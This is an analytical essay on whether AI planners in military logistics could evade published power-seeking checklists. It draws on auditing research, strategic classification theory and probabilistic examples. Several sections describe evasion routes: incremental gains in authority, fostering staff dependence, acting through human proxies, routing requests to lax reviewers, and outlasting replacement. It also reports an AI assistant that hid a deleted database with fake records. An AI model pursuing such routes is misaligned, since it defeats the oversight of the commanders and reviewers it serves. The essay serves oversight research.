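# Can a deceptive AI planner evade published checklists for power-seeking?

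## What a power-seeking checklist is, and what evading one would mean

A power-seeking checklist, or *flag list*, is a list of warning signs that help people notice when an AI system is gaining influence nobody meant it to have. A *planner* is an AI system that proposes military or operational plans for people to approve or reject. In military planning, reviewers compare each plan with the checklist. A *flag* is a listed feature of a plan or action that counts as a sign of power-seeking, such as a new permission for the planner itself.

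Such a checklist matters most when reviewers have little else to go on. If a command receives plans better than its own staff could write, the staff cannot check them by redoing the work. They also cannot audit the planner's reasoning, because its written explanation may leave out whatever drove the choice. But they can still read the plan to see who would hold which authority once they carried it out, and which systems the operation would then need. To get people to do something, the planner has to put it in the plan, where reviewers can examine it.

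### How near military planning is to this case

In September 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas called DASH 3. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft, and so did software tools from six companies and an Air Force team. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, the plans a commander chooses from, and that 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

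Those numbers somewhat overstate the tools' advantage. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, put the operators under time pressure and used unclassified approximations of real performance data. The company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned every spreadsheet beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan.

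For a reviewer, though, the largest difference between DASH 3 and the imagined command is that the Air Force's evaluators knew enough to judge which options would work. They graded the plans for viability, which covers things like fuel, timing and routes. A plan can score perfectly on all of these and still shift influence towards the system that wrote it.

Fielded systems are moving in the same direction. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents will not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions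 again in a later Air Force experiment.

The promise about commanders concerns *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide. *Real authority* is effective influence over what is decided, and it can shift even when formal authority does not. *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, describes how this might happen in a headquarters without any ill intent on the machine's part, as officers come to trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check. At DASH 3, experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some machine options unworkable. The article warns that as the output grows more coherent, fewer officers may notice a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning.

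### Why a gain in power is a warning sign

Power is useful for almost any aim. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, an agent cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and agents with quite different tasks have the same reason to keep running. Resources, information and open options also help with most aims, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard 2012 definition of a convergent instrumental goal as one whose attainment makes an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Reviewers can therefore look for features such as wider permissions and weaker review without knowing what a planner wants. Both would help a planner that secretly favoured one contractor, and both would help a planner that wanted to prolong a campaign.

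*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of the idea. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proves that in many environments the best behaviour for most reward functions (the scores an agent tries to maximise) tends towards states with more power. In Tarsney's more general setting, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. Its preferences over those outcomes are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal counts as convergent, roughly, if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. Power passes this test to a degree. But Tarsney also proves that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its aims. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when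 the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and ordinary staff work is far from that situation. If one supply plan would give the planner better data and another would give it more vehicles, neither is plainly the power-seeking choice.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) questions a different step in the argument. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and about others. Thorstad argues that showing something would be useful to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent would pursue it, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, which the well-known arguments for catastrophe require.

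That is a serious objection to the forecast of catastrophe, but a weaker one to a checklist. A checklist requires only that planners with aims their operators do not share propose self-serving plans more often than aligned planners do. Even that may not hold, because instrumental convergence applies to good aims as well as bad ones. An aligned planner ordered to keep a division supplied may properly request live access to fuel stocks, so a checklist will always flag some legitimate plans.

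### A published list

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list of this kind in February 2026 in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). Its method comes from intelligence warning, the Cold War practice of deciding in advance which signs would precede a missile launch or a military build-up, then watching for them. The paper proposes seven *indicators*, behaviours that could signal a slide towards loss of control, and separates them from *indications*, documented cases of such behaviour. One indication is an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 and then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the loss.

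| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of alignment, including planning to evade oversight |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings; manipulating operators, or coordinating with other AI systems, to gain access or escape controls |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs through misstatement or the omission of key information |
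| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, including by concealing errors |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining tools, networks, permissions or human help beyond authorised limits |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competent pursuit of a wrong objective that looked right in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of alignment over repeated use and updating |

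Published lists cover subtle as well as crude ways of seeking power. Under resource acquisition, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include recruiting human assistance through manipulation, which partly covers influence through other people. Under drift, which is gradual by definition, they describe a worrying future case in which a system modifies itself and raises its privileges step by step to avoid detection.

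The coverage still has limits. Drift here means that a system's behaviour gets worse, which is different from a system slowly gaining authority while its behaviour stays the same. Human help counts when the system obtains it by manipulation, but a person might help a planner for their own reasons. The word "unauthorized" causes the most difficulty for a command that approves plans, because approval is authorisation. A system that breaks into a supply database acquires a resource without permission and leaves odd network traffic behind, but a planner can acquire the same resource with permission if its approved plan includes access to the database.

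Tkeshelashvili and colleagues built their list for watching the whole field of AI, with a scale of warning levels that rises as incidents multiply, and a reviewer with a single plan on the desk needs something narrower. Take a fictional logistics command whose planner proposes convoy routes, stock levels and repair schedules. Before approving any plan, its reviewers ask six questions:

1. Does the plan give the planner new permissions?
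2. Does it give the planner new access, to data, networks or people?
3. Does it give the planner more resources?
4. Does it make the planner harder to replace?
5. Does it weaken review?
6. Does it hide anything?

These questions count gains whether or not they were authorised. A yes to any of them flags a feature that someone must justify or remove, but does not show that the planner did anything wrong. The last question covers only what reviewers and commanders could see if they looked, such as a missing log or an effect left out of the summary, and not the planner's motives.

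### How to measure a list

Two numbers describe how well a checklist works. The *hit rate* is the share of misaligned planners' plans that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of aligned planners' plans that it flags. Both are needed, because a checklist that flagged every plan would have a perfect hit rate but be useless.

An invented example shows how these rates combine. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 plans come from misaligned planners, the hit rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent. Reviewers will flag 8 of those 10 plans and 99 of the other 990, so about 7 percent of the 107 flagged plans come from misaligned planners, compared with 1 percent of all plans. In general, a flag multiplies the odds of misalignment by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is eight here. Most flagged plans still don't come from misaligned planners, but reviewers have a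 much better idea of where to look.

If the misaligned planners choose their plans with the list in mind and the hit rate falls to 10 percent, reviewers flag 1 misaligned plan and 99 aligned ones. Misaligned plans then make up 1 in 100 of those flagged, the same share as among all plans, so a flag no longer carries any information. If the hit rate fell below the false-alarm rate, the list would mislead reviewers, because they would flag misaligned planners less often than honest ones that ask for what they need.

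### Naive and strategic planners

Whether the hit rate falls like this depends on the planner. A *naive misaligned planner* has aims its operators do not share and does not account for being checked, so it proposes getting more access whenever that would help. A *strategic planner* also has such aims, but it knows or guesses the flags and chooses plans to avoid them.

These are the ends of a range. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) places a related quality, *situational awareness*, on a spectrum from basic to advanced. The paper defines it as a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one part of this.

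A system can also evade a check with very little understanding. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people scoring it. Similarly, if developers penalise flagged plans in training, a planner might stop producing them but keep its aims, without planning to deceive anyone. Ngo and colleagues write, "Penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior," and supervisors will find it hard to tell a reformed system from one that has learned what they don't notice. This is the reason for a *held-out check*, which developers keep out of training and never use to tune the system.

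A planner evades the logistics command's list if it gains influence through plans for which a careful reviewer would honestly answer no to all six questions. Lying is a poor way to do this because reviewers can find false statements in a plan. Three indirect routes look more promising for a strategic planner. First, it could build up authority over many plans that each add too little to notice. Only a *cumulative test*, which checks the total change over many plans instead of each plan alone, would reveal this. Second, the staff could become unable to manage without the planner long after a plan is approved. Third, the new powers could go to a *human proxy*, a person who, knowingly or not, uses powers the planner lacks to advance its aims.

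No one has shown that a planner of this kind exists. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a scale from ordinary error, through strategic misbehaviour in pursuit of an assigned or learned objective, to lasting aims incompatible with human control. The worst current cases fall in the middle of this scale. They come from staged stress tests in which researchers gave a model a goal, then threatened it with shutdown or gave it a chance to escape oversight. According to CSIS, studies have not shown that deployed frontier models hold persistent malign objectives. Ngo and colleagues also write explicitly about hypothetical future systems.

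The strategic planner is therefore a hypothesis, and some parts of it are easier to accept than others. The planner could easily know the flags, because the Institute for Security and Technology's list is public and language models learn from public text. It is harder to accept that the planner would keep the same aim across months of separate plans, in many of which it would have to give up an immediate gain to avoid raising a flag.

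## The case that published lists catch only naive misalignment

If some strategic planners exist, a published list would remove naive planners and let most strategic ones through, as any filter with a public rule would. Most of the misaligned planners left in service would then be strategic, with records as clean as those of aligned planners. This argument is the core of the case against published lists, and it depends more on arithmetic than on any theory of how AI systems think.

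### What a pass tells a reviewer

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 planners, 98 percent are aligned, 1 percent are naive and misaligned, and 1 percent are strategic. Each planner submits one plan. Reviewers flag 5 percent of the plans from aligned planners, 95 percent of those from naive ones, and 5 percent of those from strategic ones.

| Kind of planner | Number | Flagged | Passed | Share before | Share after a pass |
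|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 | 98% | 98.9% |
| Naive misaligned | 100 | 95 | 5 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Strategic | 100 | 5 | 95 | 1% | 1.01% |
| All | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 | 100% | 100% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A group's share of the planners that pass equals its original share times its chance of passing, divided by the overall chance of passing. For naive planners that is 0.01 × 0.05 ÷ 0.941, or about 0.05 percent. For strategic planners it is 0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.941, or about 1 percent, roughly the same as their original share. A pass is strong evidence that a planner is not naive, but it doesn't help distinguish strategic planners from aligned ones.

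A flag doesn't help much to identify strategic planners either. Of the 590 flagged plans, about 83 percent come from aligned planners and only 5 plans come from strategic ones.

The overall hit rate hides the difference between the two groups. Reviewers flag 100 of the 200 misaligned plans, or 50 percent, which is the average of 95 percent for one group and 5 percent for the other. A command that tested its list on known examples of power-seeking would probably get a higher rate, because those are the examples somebody noticed. It could measure a hit rate of 95 percent in good faith and still not know how well the list works against planners that take the list into account.

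All of this assumes that reviewers flag a strategic planner no more often than an aligned one. If both pass 95 percent of the time, the odds of strategic against aligned stay at 1 to 98, however good the list is at catching naive planners. The argument for this assumption is that a strategic planner could imitate an aligned one wherever the list applies. It would request live fuel data only when the job called for it, and seek influence only through features the list leaves out. That works only if the planner knows the list well, unlisted routes to influence exist, and the planner loses little by keeping to them.

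Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that researchers still disagree about whether current systems have the goal-directedness that strategic deception requires. Real planners may fall between the naive and strategic extremes, and might guess some flags but miss others. If reviewers flagged the second group of misaligned planners half the time instead of 5 percent, the group's share of the planners that pass would fall from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

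Small differences also add up over many plans. Suppose reviewers flag 10 percent of a strategic planner's plans and 5 percent of an aligned planner's, and that each plan is an independent trial. After 20 plans in a row pass unflagged, the odds that the planner is strategic fall to about a third of what they were. So the claim that lists catch only naive misalignment is too strong. The worse a planner imitates an aligned one, the more likely a list is to catch it. Duan and colleagues still treat strategic deception as the most worrying kind, because a goal-directed system may adapt to whatever check it meets. In this example, reviewers would flag only 5 percent of a fully adapted planner's plans, the same rate as for an aligned planner.

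Removing naive planners is also useful in itself, since one with access to a supply network could do a great deal of damage. In the example, a pass lowers the chance that a planner is misaligned from 2 percent to about 1.1 percent. The size of the reduction depends on how many of the 200 misaligned planners are naive. If 190 were, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.2 percent, but if only 10 were, it would still be about 1.9 percent. Nobody knows the real proportion, and counting the planners that reviewers have caught would not reveal it.

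### Harmless steps that deceive in combination

The selection argument applies only to a planner that knows or guesses the flags, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a problem he calls deep deceptiveness, in which a system gets round a check without ever thinking about the check. He is replying to people who hope to train deception out of AI systems by penalising every sign of it. He argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of certain thoughts. If misleading the operators would help a system reach its objective, he says, that is a fact about the system's situation, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using helpful facts.

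Soares illustrates this with a system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. It has been trained to drop any thought of avoiding its operators' review. The system notices that long instructions lead to long delays, but it cannot recognise that this is because people are reading them, so it treats the delay as a technical fault. Its attempts to analyse the fault keep stalling because they come too close to the forbidden subject. Another part of the system then tries to get past this by restating the problem as an abstract network, like those it uses for strategy games and routing. The operators become points in the network, and the care with which each of them checks the system's work becomes a number attached to a link. The solution is a timetable for sending requests that happens to meet less scrutiny.

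Looking for patterns in delays and restating hard problems are useful habits, and developers could not train them away without crippling the system, though they can penalise open deception without doing much harm to it. Soares concludes that good results from such training in a weaker system are poor evidence about a stronger one, which has more ways to combine what it has learned. He calls his story fanciful and does not claim the problem is insoluble. Developers could build a system with objectives that deception really would not serve, or they could understand its reasoning well enough to notice when harmless pieces start to combine.

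Something similar could happen at the logistics command. Suppose its planner learns to produce plans that start on time, and reviews of fuel requests cause most of the delays. A planner that only minimised delay might come to send requests to the desks, and at the hours, where they are approved fastest, which may be where people read them least. Each line of the plan would have an ordinary reason, and a reviewer might honestly answer no to all six questions. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele makes a related complaint about checklists for judging governments, that acceptable parts can form an unacceptable whole. The evidence would be in the approval log, where requests would cluster around the quickest approvers.

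This example also shows the limits of applying Soares's argument to checklists, because he is writing about training that targets a system's thoughts, while reviewers with a list examine its plans. A reviewer who noticed the clustering could answer yes to "Does it weaken review?" without knowing anything about the planner's reasoning, because the question is about an effect. Flags that describe effects should therefore hold up better than flags that describe intentions, such as "scheming". It is still difficult to notice an effect that no single line of the plan produces.

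A thought experiment also cannot show how often such combinations would occur. Some experimental evidence supports part of the mechanism. Duan and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for undesirable written reasoning often taught it to hide its intent instead of dropping the misbehaviour. They also report that common training methods do not consistently make models harder to monitor at current levels of ability, though directly rewarding or penalising the reasoning can. All of this evidence concerns written reasoning, and it is not known whether penalising flagged plans would have the same effect on a military planner.

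### What auditors did with red-flag lists

The third argument, unlike the first two, is about the reviewers, who may look less hard once they have a list. Financial auditors are a good group for testing this because their profession has long published lists of red flags for fraud, which managers who commit fraud can also read. The red flags include a board controlled by one family and pay that depends on aggressive sales targets.

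Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* summarises a 1989 experiment by Pincus in which some auditors assessed a company with a red-flag questionnaire and others did so without one. The questionnaire made no significant difference when the case contained no fraud, but when there was fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't. Pincus speculated that the questionnaire users considered fewer relevant facts, or that they gave good and neutral signs as much attention as bad ones while the other auditors concentrated on the bad ones.

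Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same pattern with 69 auditors, using a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower than those without one. Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures. Those auditors designed weaker tests for fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated, and were no more willing to call in fraud specialists.

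Wood tested one possible explanation, dilution, in which irrelevant facts weaken the effect of relevant ones on a person's judgement. In the experiment, 140 senior auditors rated the likelihood of fraud at a fictional textbook publisher from 0 to 9. Some also read irrelevant facts, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. When the signs of fraud were strong and there were no irrelevant facts, auditors with a red-flag list gave an average rating of 7.00, compared with 6.07 for those without. With irrelevant facts added, the averages were 6.50 with the list and 6.60 without.

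Wood concludes that the list impaired judgement, but these figures also allow a milder reading. When the evidence was free of clutter, the list made auditors more wary of a suspicious company. Adding clutter removed that benefit but did not leave them clearly worse off than auditors without a list. That still matters for a command, since an operational plan is mostly routine detail.

None of these three experiments directly measured whether a list makes people less attentive to what it leaves out. van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, came closest. They gave 55 auditors at a large Dutch firm two cases of aggressive accounting, one about the value of a patent and the other about a construction contract. About half of the auditors first filled in a checklist of whether the company had disclosed the required items. The company had disclosed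 them, but the checklist didn't cover whether the accounting method was acceptable. Auditors who had filled it in still rated the methods as more acceptable on an eleven-point scale, by 6.22 to 4.21 in the patent case and 5.78 to 4.21 in the contract case.

Auditors with the checklist sometimes marked items as missing, but the number they marked had no measurable relation to how acceptable they found the accounting. Completing the form seems to have influenced their judgment regardless of the answers they gave. The effect was larger when the auditors' client was management than when it was an independent audit committee. A reviewer who answers to a commander eager to proceed might be swayed in a similar way.

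So in at least one experiment, a list made reviewers more lenient about something it omitted. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous and the accounting broke no explicit rule, so the greater leniency was not necessarily a mistake.

### How far the auditing evidence carries

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) review the research and argue that some of the criticism applies only to generic checklists whose users weigh the answers in their heads. They expect better results from checklists tailored to the client and the task, with a formal rule for combining the answers.

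An earlier experiment, *Reliance on Decision Aids*, supports the second half of that advice. Auditors who received a suggested rating from a statistical model distinguished levels of fraud risk better than auditors with a checklist or no aid. Those who used an expert system, a program designed to involve them more in the assessment, did better still. Working in groups may also help. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) reports that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on it less.

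Naming a warning sign can also make reviewers more attentive. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016), experienced auditors judged chief executives' statements less accurately for fraudulent companies than for honest ones, unless the researchers had first told them that negative emotion is a sign of deception. *Testing an Intervention to Improve Audit Inquiry Quality* reports that auditors who know of a specific red flag ask more pointed questions. A flag can therefore be useful to a command even if the flagged feature turns out to be innocent, because it gives the reviewer a better question to ask.

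For a 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, Simon had some auditors go beyond a bare list and connect the red flags to what the company's managers were trying to achieve, such as continuing a run of rising profits. These auditors identified more of the ways the managers were likely to be committing fraud, without simply listing more suspicions of every kind. Reviewers of an AI planner would find this harder, because they don't know its aims. They could still pick a possible aim, such as favouring one contractor, and ask how well each plan would serve it.

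The comparison between auditors and military reviewers is loose in other ways. Many flags on an auditor's list are circumstances that make fraud more likely, whereas the logistics command's questions are about the gain in influence itself, which is easier to identify in a plan. Wood's and van Rinsum's participants spent roughly 25 minutes on a written case and could not question anyone. As far as the published accounts show, no one in these experiments was adapting to the auditors' list. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how reviewers behave with a list, but little about how often a strategic planner would get past one.

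### Missing a planner and making matters worse

Published lists face two objections. The first is that reviewers who use a list will miss strategic planners. If that is the only problem, a list is still worth having, because it removes naive planners and leaves reviewers no less able to catch strategic ones. The second is that a pass gives reviewers false confidence, so they drop checks that might have caught a strategic planner. The selection argument supports only the first objection, and the second needs evidence about how reviewers behave when a planner passes.

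Some of that evidence comes from *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, an experiment on what auditors do after an initial risk rating. Auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical in their later work than those who had no information about the risk. If a pass on the checklist has the same effect on reviewers, it could weaken everything they do afterwards.

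Whether this would outweigh the list's benefits depends on how many misaligned plans the list catches and how many other scrutiny would have stopped. The earlier example had 200 misaligned planners, half of them naive and half strategic. If the command's other scrutiny, such as questions from experienced staff, stops 40 percent of misaligned plans, 120 get through without a list. With a list, reviewers flag 100 and pass 100. If they stop every misaligned plan they flag and keep up the other scrutiny, 60 get through. Even if they dropped the other scrutiny for every plan that passed, 100 would get through, which is still fewer than 120.

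Suppose that only 10 of the 200 are naive. Reviewers flag about 19 plans and pass 181. Without a list, 120 would again get through. With one, the other scrutiny has to fall only from 40 percent to 33 percent before the command is worse off than it would be without one. When there are fewer naive planners to catch, less complacency is enough to cancel the list's benefit. This count treats all misaligned plans as equally harmful. If strategic planners' plans did more damage, an even smaller drop in scrutiny would cancel the benefit.

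A command could not find out whether its reviewers had grown complacent just by asking them. The auditors in van Rinsum's experiment said they had looked at the accounting critically, whether or not they had filled in the checklist. The command would learn more from a test that gives all reviewers the same plans, some with a planted problem that is not on the list, and gives the list to only half of them.

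## The case that published lists still restrain a strategic planner

The hit rate counts only the plans that reviewers flag, so it leaves out plans that a list deterred a planner from proposing. Suppose a strategic planner at the logistics command wants control over who gets fuel. The direct way is to ask for live access to the fuel database and the right to reassign stocks, but either request would raise a flag. The planner may have other ways to gain the same influence, but it would have chosen any that was quicker and surer than asking even without a list. Avoiding a flag therefore usually leaves the planner with a slower plan, a less certain one or less influence, even if reviewers never flag anything it proposes.

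A published list can limit what a planner achieves without revealing its goals. This is compatible with the Bayes calculation, in which passing a list gave reviewers almost no evidence about whether a planner was strategic.

### A published rule and someone who games it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this idea as a game between two players. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in the family home, which studies have linked to success at school. If parents learn the rule, they can fill the attic with unread books.

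The school, which the paper calls Jury, moves first by publishing a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant based on certain features. Hardt and colleagues assume the rule is public partly because a secret one could leak. The applicant, called Contestant, reads the rule and can then change their features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. Jury wants its verdict on the changed features to match the truth about the original ones. Contestant's payoff is the verdict, +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. Getting from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 2, so a rejected applicant changes their features only if some acceptable set of features costs less than 2 to reach. An applicant whom the rule already accepts changes nothing.

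Jury can work this out beforehand, so it can set a higher threshold to compensate. Suppose the school wants families that own more than 50 books, and a place is worth as much to a family as the price of 20 books. The school then publishes a threshold of 70. A family with 51 books will buy 19 more and get in, while a family with 50 won't buy any because it would have to spend the full value of the place.

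Books are an easy case because the cost of a change is the difference between two prices. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and write them as c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where the zero means getting rid of books is free. They prove that, for separable costs, Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy by shifting a threshold in this way, given enough examples to learn from.

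Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places. Half of the posts were spam. A spammer can easily change the length of a post, but removing its web link or phone number makes it much less valuable. The researchers therefore set the penalty for changing links and phone numbers at ten times the penalty for changing word count. They then calculated how spammers would respond if the true penalties differed from the assumed ones. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed penalties were far from the true ones. However, the test relied on these calculated responses and involved no real spammers.

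A flag list, too, works better when it targets features that are hard for a planner to give up. A planner can easily reword its plan, so a flag on suspicious phrases would restrain nobody. Standing access to the fuel database is harder to give up, like the spammer's link, because it is part of what a power-seeking planner is trying to gain. A command can also leave a margin, for example by asking for a justification of any access longer than a week when only a month's access would worry it. That margin burdens honest planners, just as a family with 60 books that already deserved a place has to buy 10 more. An aligned planner that needs ten days of access will raise a false alarm.

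Hardt's game treats every change as gaming, since buying books does not make a child a better pupil. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes gaming from improvement, such as a pupil studying harder to get in. When a planner drops a request for access, its plan improves because it gives the planner less power than the original would have, even though the planner's aims have not improved.

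### What the model takes for granted

The game assumes that Jury knows the cost of every change. That is reasonable for books, but reviewers who judge difficulty by what their own staff could do will misjudge a planner that does a month of staff work in an afternoon. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) proves that if the assumed costs are wrong at all, a classifier that would be perfect under them may do no better than random guessing. That is the worst case. In the spam experiment, even large errors in the assumed costs did less damage.

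One remedy, which Levanon and Rosenfeld propose in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), is to set a plausible range for how hard it is for the planner to game a checklist, then choose the rule that performs best in the worst case within that range. This protects reviewers only if the real difficulty falls inside the range, and they can't be sure it does if the planner is more capable than any they have dealt with.

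Reviewers may also not know every route to influence. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to applicants who can change their features in several ways and will choose the easiest. The reviewer then has to set a separate threshold for each way and accept only applicants who clear them all. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of ways. If the effort required for each change can take any form, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no efficient method.

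The harder problem for a command is that a list can't set a threshold for a route nobody has thought of. The list restrains a planner only to the extent that the easiest route left open is harder than the flagged route it would have preferred. If the planner could get the same influence almost as easily through an obliging officer, a flag on its own permissions would restrain it very little.

Contestant also faces only one decision at a time. Even in the repeated games that Podimata describes, each agent responds only to the current rule. But a planner that submits hundreds of plans could accept a poor result on one to help a later one.

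Acceptance in Hardt's game has a fixed value, so a high enough cost always deters. A planner with very ambitious aims might value influence so highly that no fixed cost would deter it. But delay lowers the planner's chance of getting that influence at all, however much it wants it.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a planner could reach a given level of influence in 2 months by a route the list flags, or in 14 months by a route it doesn't. Suppose also that each month there is a 5 percent chance that the command replaces the planner or discovers what it is doing, either of which would end the attempt. The chance of lasting n months is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for the flagged route, if nobody acts on the flags, and about 49 percent for the unflagged one. A list that pushed the planner onto the slower route would nearly halve its chance of success, even if reviewers never flagged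 any of its plans.

Whether the planner takes the slower, unflagged route depends on how often reviewers block flagged attempts. If they permanently block a share q of them, the flagged route succeeds with probability 0.90 × (1 − q), so the planner does better on the unflagged route only if q is above about 46 percent. If reviewers block only 20 percent, the planner does best on the flagged route, with a 72 percent chance of success. If reviewers get used to approving flagged plans because most are false alarms, the list will lose most of its restraining effect.

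The benefit also depends heavily on the monthly chance of an interruption:

| Monthly chance of replacement or discovery | Chance of finishing in 2 months | Chance of finishing in 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 23% |
| 5% | 90% | 49% |
| 1% | 98% | 87% |

All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured how long either route would take in a real headquarters. The monthly chance could be high, because developers replace their best models quickly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the most capable model at the American developer Anthropic in mid-July 2026 was an internal system called Model 2. Anthropic had published its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, three months before.

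The chance of discovery may also rise over time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the assessment of Mythos Preview, considers a copy of the model running on the company's systems without permission. The longer the copy ran, the more future safeguards it would have to get past, in addition to current ones. If the monthly chance of discovery in the example were 5 percent for six months and 10 percent after that, the 14-month route would succeed only 32 percent of the time.

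A command can also influence these numbers. Levanon and Rosenfeld consider designers who can make gaming harder at some disadvantage to themselves. If the command replaced its planner every 12 months, no single planner could complete a 14-month route, but the staff would have to get used to a new system every year.

Replacing the planner helps much less if the next one shares its aim. Suppose the 5 percent monthly risk is made up of a 4 percent chance of replacement and a 1 percent chance of discovery. If each successor can continue where the last planner stopped, only discovery ends the attempt, and the 14-month route succeeds 87 percent of the time. If successors have to start over but nobody ever discovers them, and the monthly chance of replacement is 5 percent, one of them will still eventually finish, after about 21 months on average.

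Successors could plausibly resemble the planners they replace. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Such training can pass habits from one generation to the next, but it is not evidence that a hidden aim has been passed on. A replacement from a different developer would reduce this risk.

Replacement could also become rare, perhaps because the staff relied on the planner. Military systems may stay in service much longer than a developer's newest model. A more capable planner might also complete the unflagged route faster. If it took 7 months instead of 14, its chance of success would rise from 49 to 70 percent.

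### Early warnings from clumsier planners

A command can use a list that catches only naive planners to learn something about the planners it misses, if they come from the same developer. The argument is that weaker systems with similar aims would probably appear, and hide those aims badly, before any system could hide a misaligned aim perfectly. One might ask for a permission it couldn't justify, or mention its aim in its written reasoning. If several generations serve without a slip like this, their record is some evidence that the developer's training does not produce misaligned planners. If reviewers catch a naive planner, they have a reason to look harder at every other planner from that developer. A generation without slips is weaker evidence if its developer trained it to avoid the flags.

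Anthropic makes this argument about its own models. In February 2026, much of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested on continuity with earlier models, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). According to the April update, Anthropic believes its earlier models lacked the skill to hide a consistent misaligned aim across a high volume of use. It would therefore expect to have seen warning signs if any of them had been pursuing one, and it saw none. It concludes that its way of building models tends not to produce such aims, at least in models broadly like the earlier ones.

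Anthropic nevertheless gave the argument less weight in April than before, because capability rose more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between previous releases. If capability rises in small steps, a misaligned line of models should pass through a stage when it can seek influence but can't yet hide the attempt. A large step can skip that stage. The older models' records then come from systems unlike the new one, and the new model's own record is weaker evidence because it may be better at concealment.

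Suppose three generations of planner share a misaligned aim, and their chances of a noticeable slip while in service are 60, 30 and 5 percent. The chance that none slips is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 27 percent. If all three records are clean, almost all of the evidence against a shared aim comes from the first two, since the third generation would probably have a clean record even if it had the aim. If only the third generation has the aim, the first two records provide no evidence about it.

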